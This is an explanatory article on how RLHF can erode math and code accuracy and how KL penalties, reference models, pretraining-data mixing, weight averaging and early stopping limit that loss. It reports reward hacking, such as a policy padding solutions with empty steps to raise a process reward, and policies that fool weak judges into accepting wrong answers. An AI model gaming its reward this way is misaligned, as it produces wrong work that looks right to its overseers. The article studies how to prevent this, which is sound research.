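# KL penalties, reference models, pretraining-data mixing and weight averaging as protections for math and code accuracy in RLHF

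## What can RLHF damage, and what protections are there?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to give answers that people like. Human raters compare answers, a second model learns to predict the raters' choices, and the language model then learns to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Most chatbots have gone through some version of this training. It may also make a model worse at school arithmetic or writing short programs, even as it makes the model more pleasant to talk to. Engineers have several ways to limit this loss.

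### From raw text to a chat model

One arithmetic problem is enough to follow the process. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints this one from a widely used set: Natalia sold clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May. How many did she sell in the two months? She sold half of 48, or 24, in May, so the total is 48 + 24 = 72.

Developers first pretrain the model on a very large body of text, mostly from the internet, adjusting its parameters (its weights) until it predicts each next token, a word or piece of a word, from the ones before. Plenty of that text contains arithmetic, so the pretrained model has some ability to reach 72, the answer to Natalia's problem. But by default it continues text. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) asked OpenAI's pretrained GPT-3 for a short story in French about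 a time-travelling frog, and it produced three more writing assignments instead. Given Natalia's problem, a model like that might well produce a second word problem.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) deals with most of this. People write good answers to a range of prompts (about 13,000 in Ouyang and colleagues' project), and the developers continue training the model on those demonstrations. RLHF usually starts from the resulting SFT model, which would typically answer Natalia's problem with two lines of working and a total.

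The model can be thought of as a policy, meaning a probability distribution over answers to a prompt, and RLHF changes that distribution. In a made-up example, an SFT model might put 80% of its probability on solutions that end in 72, 10% on solutions that end in 24 (May's clips alone), and spread the rest over other solutions.

Developers first collect human comparisons of answers. Ouyang and colleagues had raters rank between four and nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, then trained a reward model on the rankings. The reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single score. Training adjusts the scores so that the gap between two of them predicts the raters' choice. The probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function. A gap of 1 corresponds to a probability of 73%, and a gap of 2 to 88%.

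A reward model built this way from general preferences is a chat reward model. It does not check arithmetic. Its score for "72" estimates how much raters would like the answer, so the score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the quality developers want. The estimate is rough. Ouyang and colleagues' reward models predicted the choices of unfamiliar raters 69.6% of the time, slightly less often than the raters agreed with one another (about 73%). The team had no mathematics category for its prompts, nearly half of which were requests to generate text, and it generally told raters to skip material beyond their expertise.

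In the last step of RLHF, the policy starts as a copy of the SFT model and answers new prompts, and a learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A frozen copy of the SFT model usually serves as the reference policy, and training subtracts a penalty from the score when the policy departs from it.

The classic algorithm for this step is proximal policy optimization (PPO). The policy samples an answer, the reward model scores it, and another network, the value function, predicts the expected score. PPO then makes the tokens of better-than-expected answers more probable and those of worse-than-expected answers less probable. It also limits how far each update can move the policy, but thousands of small updates can still move it far from its starting point.

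*Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which needs no separate reward model and no sampling during training. Developers take pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and raise the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. The implicit reward is a constant β times the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for an answer and the reference policy's. Rafailov and colleagues proved that this aims at the same optimum as maximizing a learned reward with a penalty for drift, so DPO also has a reference policy and a strength setting (β), though they are less visible.

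A program can grade the problem about Natalia's clips without a rater's opinion, by extracting the final number and comparing it with 72. A reward computed this way is called a verifiable reward. *PreFT* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning models so that they are efficient to run afterwards, gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, with no credit for good working. For code, it runs the program against hidden tests and gives 0 for a syntax error, a crash or a timeout. Cover letters and travel advice can't be checked this way, so chat reward models are still used.

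### What the benchmarks measure

Researchers usually check for damage to math and code accuracy with four test sets, all from 2021. These are now easy for the strongest models, but researchers still use them because most experiments in this area involve small open models, which miss a fair share of the problems.

Natalia's problem comes from GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school word problems introduced in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021). Each problem takes two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. MATH, introduced in *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021), is much harder. It has 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, in seven subjects and five levels of difficulty. A computer science PhD student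 who didn't especially like mathematics got about 40% on a sample. On both sets, a program normally checks only the final answer, so a correct answer reached by bad reasoning still counts.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced HumanEval, a code benchmark of 164 handwritten Python problems with an average of 7.7 tests each. A typical problem is to add up the odd numbers in even positions of a list. *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP, which has 974 tasks for entry-level programmers, with three tests each.

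Scores on the code sets are usually reported as pass@1, the share of problems that a single attempt solves. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing many samples per problem. If 50 of 200 programs for a problem pass every test, that problem contributes 0.25, and pass@1 is the average over all problems. A program can pass every test and still be wrong. *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) added many more tests to HumanEval, and pass@1 fell by up to 19.3%. HumanEval is also small. Each problem is worth 0.6 of a percentage point, so a reported loss of three or four points amounts to about five to seven problems.

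### The alignment tax and its two causes

When preference training weakens a model's other abilities, the loss is called the alignment tax. Ouyang and colleagues (2022) used the term for drops from the pretrained GPT-3's scores on reading comprehension, commonsense sentence completion and French-to-English translation. *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF* (Lin, Lin and colleagues, 2023) also covered reading, common sense and translation, but measured the drops from the SFT model's scores. Neither paper reported the tax on math or code.

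A recent measurement does cover them. Kim, Lian and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Data Selection for Mitigating the Alignment Tax in Large Language Models*, ran DPO on two open chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, with the helpfulness or the harmlessness half of HH-RLHF, a public set of human preference pairs. These were finished chat models and not bare SFT models. The percentages of problems solved before and after were:

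| Model and preference data | GSM8K before | GSM8K after | HumanEval before | HumanEval after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, helpfulness | 84.91 | 76.27 | 66.46 | 62.80 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, harmlessness | 84.91 | 76.57 | 66.46 | 60.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, helpfulness | 84.08 | 83.85 | 84.15 | 79.27 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, harmlessness | 84.08 | 80.74 | 84.15 | 84.15 |

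Llama's drop on GSM8K is large, roughly 114 of 1,319 problems in the helpfulness run. The drops on HumanEval are between zero and nine problems, and some of that could be chance. Qwen's GSM8K score hardly changed after training on the same helpfulness data, so the size of the drop depends a good deal on the model.

One possible cause of lower arithmetic accuracy after training on chat preferences is forgetting, in which the updates for one task disturb what another task relied on. The policy gets worse at Natalia's problem although nothing in the training rewarded a wrong answer to it. Kim and colleagues have some evidence for this. They sorted the preference pairs into fifths by how much more probable the starting model made one answer than the other, and trained a separate Llama on each fifth. Average accuracy over five benchmarks fell by 0.08 points with the pairs that had the smallest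 gaps and by 3.48 points with those that had the largest. However, they count any drop in accuracy as forgetting, whatever caused it.

The other cause is reward error. A chat reward model may score some wrong answers above right ones, which trains the policy to give wrong answers. Dokmeci, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Diversification Methods In Alignment Enhance Math Performance In LLMs*, tested several leading reward models on GSM8K by comparing their scores for model-written solutions with their scores for the reference solutions. Wrong solutions outscored the reference on about 3% to 12% of all problems, including those that the writing model got right. The rate was higher among wrong solutions alone. Of those written by Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the Nemotron reward model scored 43 of 216 above the reference, and the original Skywork model scored 161 of 239 above it. Skywork also scored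 1,048 of 1,080 correct solutions above the reference, so it was probably responding more to the style of a chat answer than to the arithmetic.

RLHF compares the policy's answers with each other rather than with a textbook solution, so comparing the scores of right and wrong answers from the same model is more informative. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) reports that on GSM8K these scores overlap substantially, and that a non-trivial fraction of correct answers score below wrong answers to the same prompt.

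Errors in the reward can lower accuracy even when the model forgets nothing. Cobbe and colleagues trained a verifier, a model that estimates whether a solution is correct, and used it to pick the best of many candidate solutions from a model whose weights stayed fixed. Accuracy rose up to about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall, because a wider search turned up more wrong solutions that the verifier scored highly. In training, the same effect leads to overoptimization, where the proxy reward keeps rising while true quality falls.

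In principle, the reward model's scores can distinguish the two causes. If the policy has lost the ability to do the calculation, its new answer should often score lower than its old one. If the reward model is at fault, the new answer is wrong but scores higher.

### Four protections

The most common protection is the KL penalty, which subtracts from the reward an amount proportional to the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence of the policy from the reference model. A coefficient, β, sets the penalty's strength. KL divergence measures how much the two models' output probabilities differ, and it is zero when they match. In the direction that RLHF normally uses, it becomes large when the policy puts substantial probability on answers that are unlikely under the reference model, as Lambert explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

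A KL penalty keeps the model being trained close to a reference model, so choosing a good reference model also helps protect accuracy. Developers usually choose the SFT model, but they can also use the pretrained model or an earlier checkpoint from the RL run. If the reference model is poor at arithmetic, staying close to it keeps the trained model poor at arithmetic too.

Pretraining-data mixing adds ordinary pretraining text to RLHF training. Ouyang and colleagues' version, PPO-ptx, adds a term to the PPO objective that raises the likelihood of this text, weighted by a coefficient γ. Weight averaging changes the model's weights after training. Lin and colleagues used a weighted mean of the model's parameters from before and after RLHF.

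Suppose RLHF on cover letters and travel plans has cut how often the policy answers 72 from 80% to 65%, although the reward model still scores 72 above 24. This is forgetting, and any of the four protections might help, since each keeps or restores something of an earlier model that was usually right. Some evidence suggests that staying close to the original model matters. Lambert reports that in work by Shenfeld and colleagues, the KL divergence between the original and trained models, measured on the new task, accounted for almost all the variation in how much the model forgot its old tasks (R² = 0.96).

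Now suppose instead that the reward model scores a friendly, neatly laid out answer of 24 above a curt but correct 72. RLHF then makes 24 more likely, because that increases the reward. Mixing in web text may preserve the model's ability to do arithmetic. A KL penalty or averaging with the old weights makes the shift toward 24 smaller, but also reduces the improvements that raters wanted. None of the four protections changes which answer scores higher. That requires a better reward model or a program that checks for 72. Such a program removes the error on Natalia's problem, but it doesn't protect the model's Python if the training prompts are all sums.

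## What happens to math and code accuracy as the reward score rises?

As the reward score rises, math and code accuracy often improves for a while and then falls. Accuracy doesn't fall in every run, though, and in some it never improves. The outcome depends on the preference data, how well the reward model separates right answers from wrong ones, and how long training lasts.

### Gains and losses from one starting model

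Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, compared 14 sets of preference data by running DPO on each of them from the same SFT model. The model was Tülu 2 13B, a version of Meta's Llama 2 with 13 billion parameters. Their reasoning score averages GSM8K with Big-Bench Hard, a mixed collection of difficult reasoning tasks. Their coding score averages HumanEval and MBPP, both with extra tests, and uses pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts passes. Some of the results:

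| Preference data for DPO | Reasoning | Coding |
|---|---|---|
| None (the SFT model) | 47.8 | 45.1 |
| Chatbot Arena 2024 | 50.4 | 37.7 |
| Chatbot Arena 2023 | 50.2 | 45.9 |
| StackExchange | 46.8 | 39.6 |
| HH-RLHF | 46.0 | 43.6 |
| UltraFeedback | 50.9 | 45.9 |

Chatbot Arena is a website where visitors vote for one of two models' answers. Training on its 2024 votes lowered the model's coding score by 7.4 points and raised its reasoning score by 2.6. Training on the website's 2023 votes raised the coding score slightly. The coding score rose with seven of the 14 datasets and fell with the other seven.

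The drop in coding accuracy after the 2024 votes may be partly due to less variety in the model's answers. If a model's ten attempts become nearly identical, pass@10 can fall even when a single attempt is as likely to be correct as before.

Accuracy also depends on the training algorithm. When Ivison and colleagues gave PPO and DPO the same comparisons from five of the datasets, the PPO models averaged 2.9 points higher on coding and 1.3 points higher on reasoning. With Nectar, a large synthetic dataset, DPO reduced the coding score to 39.0, while PPO left it at 45.6. The PPO models were far more likely to write out their working on math problems, which could explain some of the difference in reasoning.

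PPO on a chat reward model can even improve arithmetic. The 13B policy's GSM8K accuracy rose from 46% to 58% with a 70B reward model trained on UltraFeedback, a set of answers rated by GPT-4, although the reward model had no answer key.

The worst result also involved the same reward model. On a model built from Llama 3 8B, PPO raised the reasoning score from 58.6 to 60.8. When the team switched to a prompt set with more math and code questions, reasoning fell to 40.6, and coding fell from 56.4 to 48.2. The same switch had made little difference to the 13B model, and Ivison and colleagues don't explain the drop. The reward model may have scored the new questions badly, since in a separate GSM8K experiment it had worked poorly with math prompts unlike those in its training data.

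### One run over three epochs

Those scores all come from the end of training. Ivison and colleagues also tested one PPO run during training, using the 13B policy and the 70B reward model. They trained for three epochs, or passes through the prompts, instead of one, with about 950 updates per epoch.

GSM8K accuracy peaked at about the end of the first epoch and then declined. IFEval, which tests instructions that a program can check, such as a minimum length, peaked after about half an epoch. AlpacaEval 2 kept rising through all three epochs.

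AlpacaEval 2 measures how often GPT-4 prefers the model's answers to those of a reference model. The reward model had also learned from GPT-4's preferences, so AlpacaEval 2 is much like a second measurement of the reward score. Someone who used only that benchmark to decide when to stop training would have trained for three epochs or longer and ended up with a model worse at arithmetic than it was after one.

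This was a single run, so the exact timing may not carry over to other models. But the team also had trouble with long training in pilot experiments, where training past one epoch brought no improvement and sometimes collapsed.

### A formula for the rise and fall

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured overoptimization and fitted a formula to it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments would have cost too much, so they used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of humans and treated its score, which they called the gold score, as the truth. The gold model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, which they used to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

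They then ran PPO on the proxy score, with no KL penalty, and tracked both scores. The proxy score kept climbing. The gold score rose, peaked and fell, roughly as follows:

R(d) = d × (α − b × log d)

- R is the gain in gold score over the starting model.
- d is how far the policy has moved, measured as the square root of its KL divergence from the starting model.
- α sets how fast the gold score rises at first.
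- b sets how strongly further movement eats into the gain. The original paper writes it as β, but it has nothing to do with the KL coefficient.

Both α and b come from fitting the curve to data, and the logarithm is the natural one.

The gold score peaks where the curve's slope, α − b − b × log d, is zero, which is at d = e^(α/b − 1). With made-up values of α = 1 and b = 0.4, the peak is at d = e^1.5, or about 4.5 (a KL divergence of about 20), and the gold score there is 1.8 above its starting value. If training continues, the gold score falls back to its starting value at d = e^2.5, or about 12.2 (a KL divergence of about 148). After that, the policy has a lower gold score than the model it started from, although its proxy score is still rising.

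A bigger proxy reward model delays the peak. Gao and colleagues found that b shrinks as the proxy grows, while α hardly changes. Lowering b to 0.33 in the example moves the peak to a KL divergence of about 58 and raises the gain there to about 2.5. A bigger policy shifts the peak much less. Policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

These results don't predict when GSM8K accuracy will peak. The gold score is another reward model's rating of answers to general instructions, and accuracy on math problems may follow a different curve. No single KL divergence is safe for every method, either. Picking the best of n answers produces a KL divergence from the original model of exactly log n − (n − 1)/n. Cobbe and colleagues' search with a verifier peaked at about 400 candidates, a KL divergence of only about 5. RL typically has a much larger KL divergence than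 best-of-n for the same gain or loss.

### Why accuracy can turn

A chat reward model carries some information about correctness, because it tends to score right answers higher than wrong ones. Ivison and colleagues sampled 16 answers to each problem from Tülu 2 13B and kept the one that their 70B reward model scored highest. GSM8K accuracy rose from 46% to 67%, and pass@1 on the extended HumanEval rose from 19.3% to 37.2%.

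The tendency has many exceptions. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* reports that scores for correct and incorrect GSM8K answers overlap. The researchers paired correct answers with high-scoring wrong ones and discarded every pair in which the correct answer led by less than two points, but the two sets of scores still overlapped heavily.

A made-up version of Natalia's problem shows how such a reward can first help and then hurt. Suppose the SFT model gives a correct solution, which scores 1, 60% of the time. It gives a careless wrong solution, which scores 0, 39% of the time. The remaining 1% of the time, it gives a polished solution that ends in 24 and scores 2. Each round of training multiplies a solution's probability by e (about 2.7) for every point of its score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 100%.

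| Round | Correct answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 0.62 |
| 1 | 78% | 0.85 |
| 2 | 83% | 1.03 |
| 3 | 73% | 1.22 |
| 4 | 52% | 1.47 |
| 5 | 29% | 1.71 |

The first two rounds mostly replace careless answers with correct ones. After round 2, few careless answers are left, and the polished wrong answer starts to replace correct ones, so accuracy falls. The average score rises throughout, so it can't be used to detect this fall.

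A fall in true quality requires something like the polished 24, an answer that consistently scores too high and that the policy can learn to repeat. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's only error were independent, well-behaved random noise, true quality would rise more slowly than the proxy but never fall.

Accuracy can also decline late in training because the updates become noisy. *Investigating on RLHF methodology* (Kutalev and Markoff, 2024) traces this to a common PPO setting that rescales the learning signal in every batch to a standard size. In a batch of two answers, signals of 4 and 6 become −1 and +1, and so do signals of 4.99 and 5.01. Once the reward score stops improving, the remaining differences are mostly noise, but the updates are as large as before and gradually damage the model. This damage is closer to forgetting than to reward error, and a more accurate reward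 model wouldn't necessarily prevent it.

### Accuracy under learned rewards

The turn in accuracy is clearest when researchers train on problems that a program can check but take the reward from a model. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) did this in *(N, K)-Puzzle* with a 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which is small by current standards. The model had to combine three or four numbers to reach a target. For 2, 3, 4 and 6 with a target of 24, one solution is 4 + 6 = 10, 10 − 2 = 8, 8 × 3 = 24.

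In one PPO run, the checking program supplied the reward, and accuracy kept improving. In another, the reward came from a reward model trained on the program's results, and accuracy improved for about 2,500 steps and then fell below the starting level.

The reward model had looked almost perfect beforehand. When it picked the best of five answers from the SFT model, accuracy was 60%, against 61.9% when the program picked. On kinds of puzzle that the models hadn't trained on, with 20 answers to choose from, accuracy was 12.7% when the reward model picked and 26.9% when the program did. PPO causes a similar problem, because the policy learns to write answers unlike those the reward model learned from. In a run with nothing to limit this drift, accuracy quickly dropped to zero. One wrong answer from that run reached 23 instead of 24 and scored 4.2, while a correct answer to another puzzle scored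 6.0. Testing the reward model on the SFT model's answers is therefore a poor way to predict how well it will do later in training.

*On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu and colleagues, 2024) reports a collapse in MATH accuracy even though part of the reward came from the answer key. Training Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct using PPO with a reward for correct final answers raised accuracy from 24.9% to 30.6%. Adding a process reward model, which scores each step of a solution, brought accuracy down to 11.2% after one epoch. This was a math reward model, so its errors may differ from those of a model that scores chat answers.

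The reward was the sum of the step scores, so longer solutions could receive a higher reward. The policy learned to pad its solutions with empty steps, some of them a single word or an emoji. When the team capped the step scores and rewarded only the differences between neighbouring steps' scores, padding no longer increased the reward, and accuracy reached 31.4%.

More recent runs use AI judges. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained two small Qwen2.5 models on GSM8K with GRPO, a relative of PPO that compares several answers to the same problem instead of using a value function. Each judge read the problem and a solution and estimated whether the final answer was correct, without seeing the right answer. There was no KL penalty. These are the results on 200 held-out problems for the Qwen2.5 judges, with a correct-answer reward for comparison:

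| Policy | Source of reward | Accuracy, start → step 150 | Answers the judge accepted, start → step 150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 1.5B judge | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% |
| 0.5B | 3B judge | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% |
| 0.5B | 7B judge | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% |
| 0.5B | Correct answers | 33% → 32% | – |
| 1.5B | 1.5B judge | 61% → 43% | 78% → 99% |
| 1.5B | 3B judge | 61% → 59% | 69% → 90% |
| 1.5B | 7B judge | 61% → 61% | 66% → 78% |
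| 1.5B | Correct answers | 61% → 65% | – |

The weakest judge eventually accepted nearly every answer from the smaller policy, though only 9% were correct. Chance could explain differences of three or four points, but not a drop that large. These runs also lack the early rise. Across 12 pairings of policy and judge, average held-out accuracy never rose by more than 4 points. The larger policy did have room to improve, since the correct-answer reward raised its accuracy by 5.4 points on a bigger test of 500 problems.

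Some of the accepted mistakes were small. In one problem, three people draw 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The policy worked out the three numbers correctly but gave their sum as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted the solution. Wang did not test chat reward models, which might well do worse than these judges.

With a better judge, accuracy can rise without a visible downturn. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) uses a judge whose confidence is meant to match how often it is right. Over 100 training steps, accuracy on math problems rose from 72.2% to 76.8% and never dropped between checkpoints. Training on the answer key gave a statistically indistinguishable result.

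A hundred steps may be too few to rule out a later fall. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward that treated the majority answer among 16 solutions as correct. Accuracy at first matched that of training with an answer-checking reward, but it collapsed after 150 steps because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time. By contrast, *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) describes a Qwen3-4B model trained with a reward for correct answers. Its accuracy on training problems rose from 7% to a plateau of 50–54% after about 150 steps and was still 50% at step 460.

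### Stopping early

If accuracy peaks partway through training, developers can stop there. Kutalev and Markoff did this with a 7-billion-parameter model. As PPO raised its preference score, they kept testing it on GSM8K, HumanEval, MMLU (a broad multiple-choice exam) and other benchmarks, and stopped training when any benchmark score began to drop. The final model lost little or nothing on the benchmarks. In side-by-side comparisons with the SFT model, though, it was better at some types of task and worse at others, so the benchmarks hadn't covered everything that got worse.

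Early stopping requires measuring accuracy directly on problems outside the training set. The reward score can't show when to stop because it rises both before and after accuracy peaks. Accuracy on the training samples can also mislead. With the 3B judge, Wang's larger policy went from 51% to a peak of 74% on its own training samples, while held-out accuracy barely changed. The training samples were drawn at random from the policy, whereas the held-out test used greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next token. Training had mostly made the random samples agree with the greedy answer, whether or not it was right.

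The problems should also be new to the model, because its score on problems it saw in pretraining can rise without it learning any mathematics. In *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025), random rewards noticeably raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on MATH-500, a 500-problem subset of MATH, but left Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy unchanged or lowered it. The paper attributes this to data contamination, meaning that the Qwen model had probably seen the benchmark's problems in pretraining.

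A small test set makes the peak hard to find. For a model that solves 60% of problems, the standard error is nearly 4 points on HumanEval's 164 problems and about 1.3 points on GSM8K's 1,319. A rule that stops training at the first dip in accuracy could easily be triggered by noise. If developers instead pick the best of 20 checkpoints, luck has probably raised its score a little. They can choose the checkpoint on one set of problems and report its accuracy on another. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* used a validation set to choose the checkpoint.

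Even a precise check may not identify one best place to stop. In the three-epoch Tülu run, stopping at the IFEval peak would have missed half an epoch of progress on GSM8K. The best checkpoints are even more spread out in *TUDUM* (2026), which trained a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model to reason in Turkish. During RL on math problems, scores peaked at step 50 on the AIME 2024 competition, step 100 on IFEval, step 150 on GPQA (a set of hard science questions) and step 200 on a Turkish version of MMLU. Developers have to decide which abilities matter most, and may have to give up later improvements in chat, since AlpacaEval 2 scores were still rising when GSM8K accuracy had begun to fall. Where accuracy drops almost from the beginning, as with Wang's weakest judge, the best checkpoint is hardly better than the SFT model.

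Other methods change the reward so that training can safely run for longer. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) compares each answer's score with that of a reference answer and passes the difference through a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that levels off. Going from a tie to a one-point lead adds 0.23 to the reward, while going from a four-point lead to a five-point lead adds only 0.01. The policy therefore gains little from extreme scores, but a wrong answer that outscored a right one before shaping still does afterward. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Brown-Cohen and Kenton) adds an opponent that argues against the policy, which makes the judge harder to fool. *Scaling Multi-Objective Optimization* (He, 2024) describes a Meta method that uses several judges to catch reward hacking. With Llama 3.0 70B, this method did better than PPO and DPO on a mix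 of tasks that included math and coding.

The KL penalty is a more common way to limit training, and in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments it affected the gold score much as early stopping did.

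## How does the KL penalty work, and what does it leave unprotected?

A short formula shows how far a KL penalty lets the policy move for a given difference in score, and when a wrong answer will replace a right one.

### The penalised objective and its solution

For a prompt x, the KL divergence of the policy π from the reference policy π_ref is:

KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σ π(y | x) × ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

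The sum runs over every possible answer y, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each answer contributes the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities, weighted by how often the policy gives that answer. Training with the penalty tries to maximise:

average of r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r is the reward model's score, and the average covers the training prompts and the policy's own answers to them. For a single prompt this problem has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues and Lambert both derive:

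1. Write the objective as one average over the policy's answers, of r(y) − β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)).
2. Divide by −β. The task is now to minimise the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) − r(y)/β.
3. Since r(y)/β is the logarithm of exp(r(y)/β), the two terms combine into the logarithm of π(y) divided by π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β).
4. The products π_ref(y) exp(r(y)/β) don't generally add up to 1. Call their sum Z and divide each by it, which gives a proper distribution, π*. The quantity to minimise becomes KL(π ‖ π*) − ln Z.
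5. Z doesn't depend on π, and a KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match. The best policy is therefore π* itself.

In full:

π*(y) = π_ref(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Dividing this formula for one answer by the same formula for another removes Z. The odds between the two answers are then their odds under the reference policy, multiplied by e raised to the difference in their scores divided by β. Adding a constant to every score therefore leaves the odds unchanged. Doubling every score has the same effect as halving β, so a β of 0.05 may be strict with one reward model and loose with another.

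### Two answers to one problem

Suppose the reference policy answers Natalia's problem correctly with probability 0.6 and gives a polished wrong answer with probability 0.4. The reward model scores the wrong answer 0.5 higher, which corresponds to raters preferring it 62% of the time. With β = 0.5, the wrong answer's weight grows from 0.4 to 0.4 × e^(0.5/0.5), or 1.09, while the correct answer's weight stays at 0.6. The total weight is now 1.69, so the probability of the correct answer falls from 0.6 to 0.6/1.69, or 0.36.

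The table gives its probability for three values of β, and also for the opposite case, in which the correct answer scores 0.5 higher:

| β | Wrong answer scores higher | Correct answer scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | 0.54 | 0.66 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.996 |

The wrong answer becomes more likely than the correct one when 0.4 × e^(g/β) exceeds 0.6, where g is the wrong answer's lead in score. This happens when g is greater than β ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41β. At β = 2 the wrong answer needs a lead of 0.81 points. At β = 0.1 it needs only 0.04, which corresponds to raters preferring it 51% of the time.

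The penalty also limits gains, as the right-hand column shows. At β = 2 it prevents most of the damage, but when the reward model is right, accuracy rises only from 60% to 66%. The effect is stronger on hard problems. If the reference policy solves a problem 1% of the time, the correct answer's reward must exceed the wrong answer's by β ln(0.99/0.01), about 4.6β, before the correct answer becomes more likely.

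These are the probabilities at the optimum, and real training may stop well short of it. In the previous section's made-up table, each round multiplied a solution's probability by e for every point of its score. Round 2 is exactly the optimal policy for β = 1/2, with 83% correct, and round 5 is the optimal policy for β = 1/5, with 29% correct. In this example, weakening the penalty moved the policy along the same path as training for longer, which helps explain why the penalty acted much like early stopping in Gao, Schulman and Hilton's experiments.

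### Inside PPO and DPO

No program can sum over every possible answer, so PPO uses the answers it samples. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so its log ratio is the sum of the tokens' log ratios. Ivison and colleagues subtract β times the log ratio at every token and add the reward model's score at the last token. The 2026 textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* still describes this as the usual arrangement.

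Here is a made-up four-token answer with β = 0.1 and a reward model score of 1.5:

| Token | Policy | Reference | Log ratio | Reward for the token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She | 0.30 | 0.60 | −0.69 | +0.07 |
| sold | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 1.10 | −0.11 |
| (end of answer) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0 | +1.50 |

The rewards add up to 1.46. The first token gets a small bonus because the policy now gives it less probability than the reference policy does. The penalty on a single token can be positive or negative, but its average over many samples must be zero or more. *Back to Basics* (2024) describes a PPO setup in which later rewards count in full, so the credit for choosing an early token includes the final score and any penalties on later tokens.

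Developers can hold β constant or adjust it during training to reach a chosen KL divergence. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) tried both.

DPO reaches the penalty by another route. Rearranging the formula for π* gives each answer's reward as β ln(π*(y)/π_ref(y)) + β ln Z. The chance that a rater prefers one answer depends only on the difference between two rewards, so Z cancels. For a chosen answer c and a rejected answer d, the DPO loss is:

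−ln σ( β ln(π(c)/π_ref(c)) − β ln(π(d)/π_ref(d)) )

If 62% of a large set of comparisons favour the polished wrong answer, the loss is lowest at the same probabilities as in the table above, 0.36 for the correct answer at β = 0.5. Most datasets, however, contain each pair only once. The loss on a single pair keeps falling however far the two answers move apart, so β determines how soon the updates fade but doesn't set a fixed stopping point. For a pair's update to shrink to a tenth of its maximum weight, the odds between the two answers must change 81-fold at β = 0.5 and about 3.5-billion-fold at β = 0.1. Even the larger change is possible when answers are hundreds of tokens long.

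### Estimating the divergence from samples

In the four-token example, a single sampled answer stands in for the whole KL divergence. Schulman (2020), in *Approximating KL Divergence*, compared three ways to make such an estimate. Let ρ be the reference policy's probability for the sampled answer (or token) divided by the policy's:

- k1 = −ln ρ
- k2 = ½ (ln ρ)²
- k3 = ρ − 1 − ln ρ

Take the two-answer example, with the policy at 0.36 for the correct answer and 0.64 for the wrong one. The true KL divergence from the reference policy is 0.117. The estimates are:

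| Estimator | If the policy samples the correct answer | If it samples the wrong answer | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | −0.51 | 0.47 | 0.117 |
| k2 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.118 |
| k3 | 0.16 | 0.10 | 0.117 |

k1 is correct on average, but it varies widely between samples and is often negative. k3 adds ρ − 1, which averages zero over the policy's samples and cancels most of that variation. In one of Schulman's tests, on two normal distributions with a KL divergence of 0.005, the standard deviation of k1 was 20 times the true value, compared with 1.42 times for k2 and k3. When the true value was 0.5, k2 was 25% too high on average, while k3 still had no bias. By these measures k3 is the best of the three, and it became the standard choice in GRPO.

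*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* reduces the noise differently, with a Rao–Blackwellized estimator. At each position, the estimator averages over all possible next tokens instead of relying on the one the policy sampled.

### In the reward or in the loss

A good estimate of the KL divergence doesn't necessarily make a good penalty, because training uses the penalty's gradient, not its value. The gradient depends on whether the estimate is part of the reward or the loss. PPO usually puts it in the reward, where the program subtracts it from the score as a fixed number and makes answers with low totals less likely. GRPO puts it in the loss, where the program differentiates it directly.

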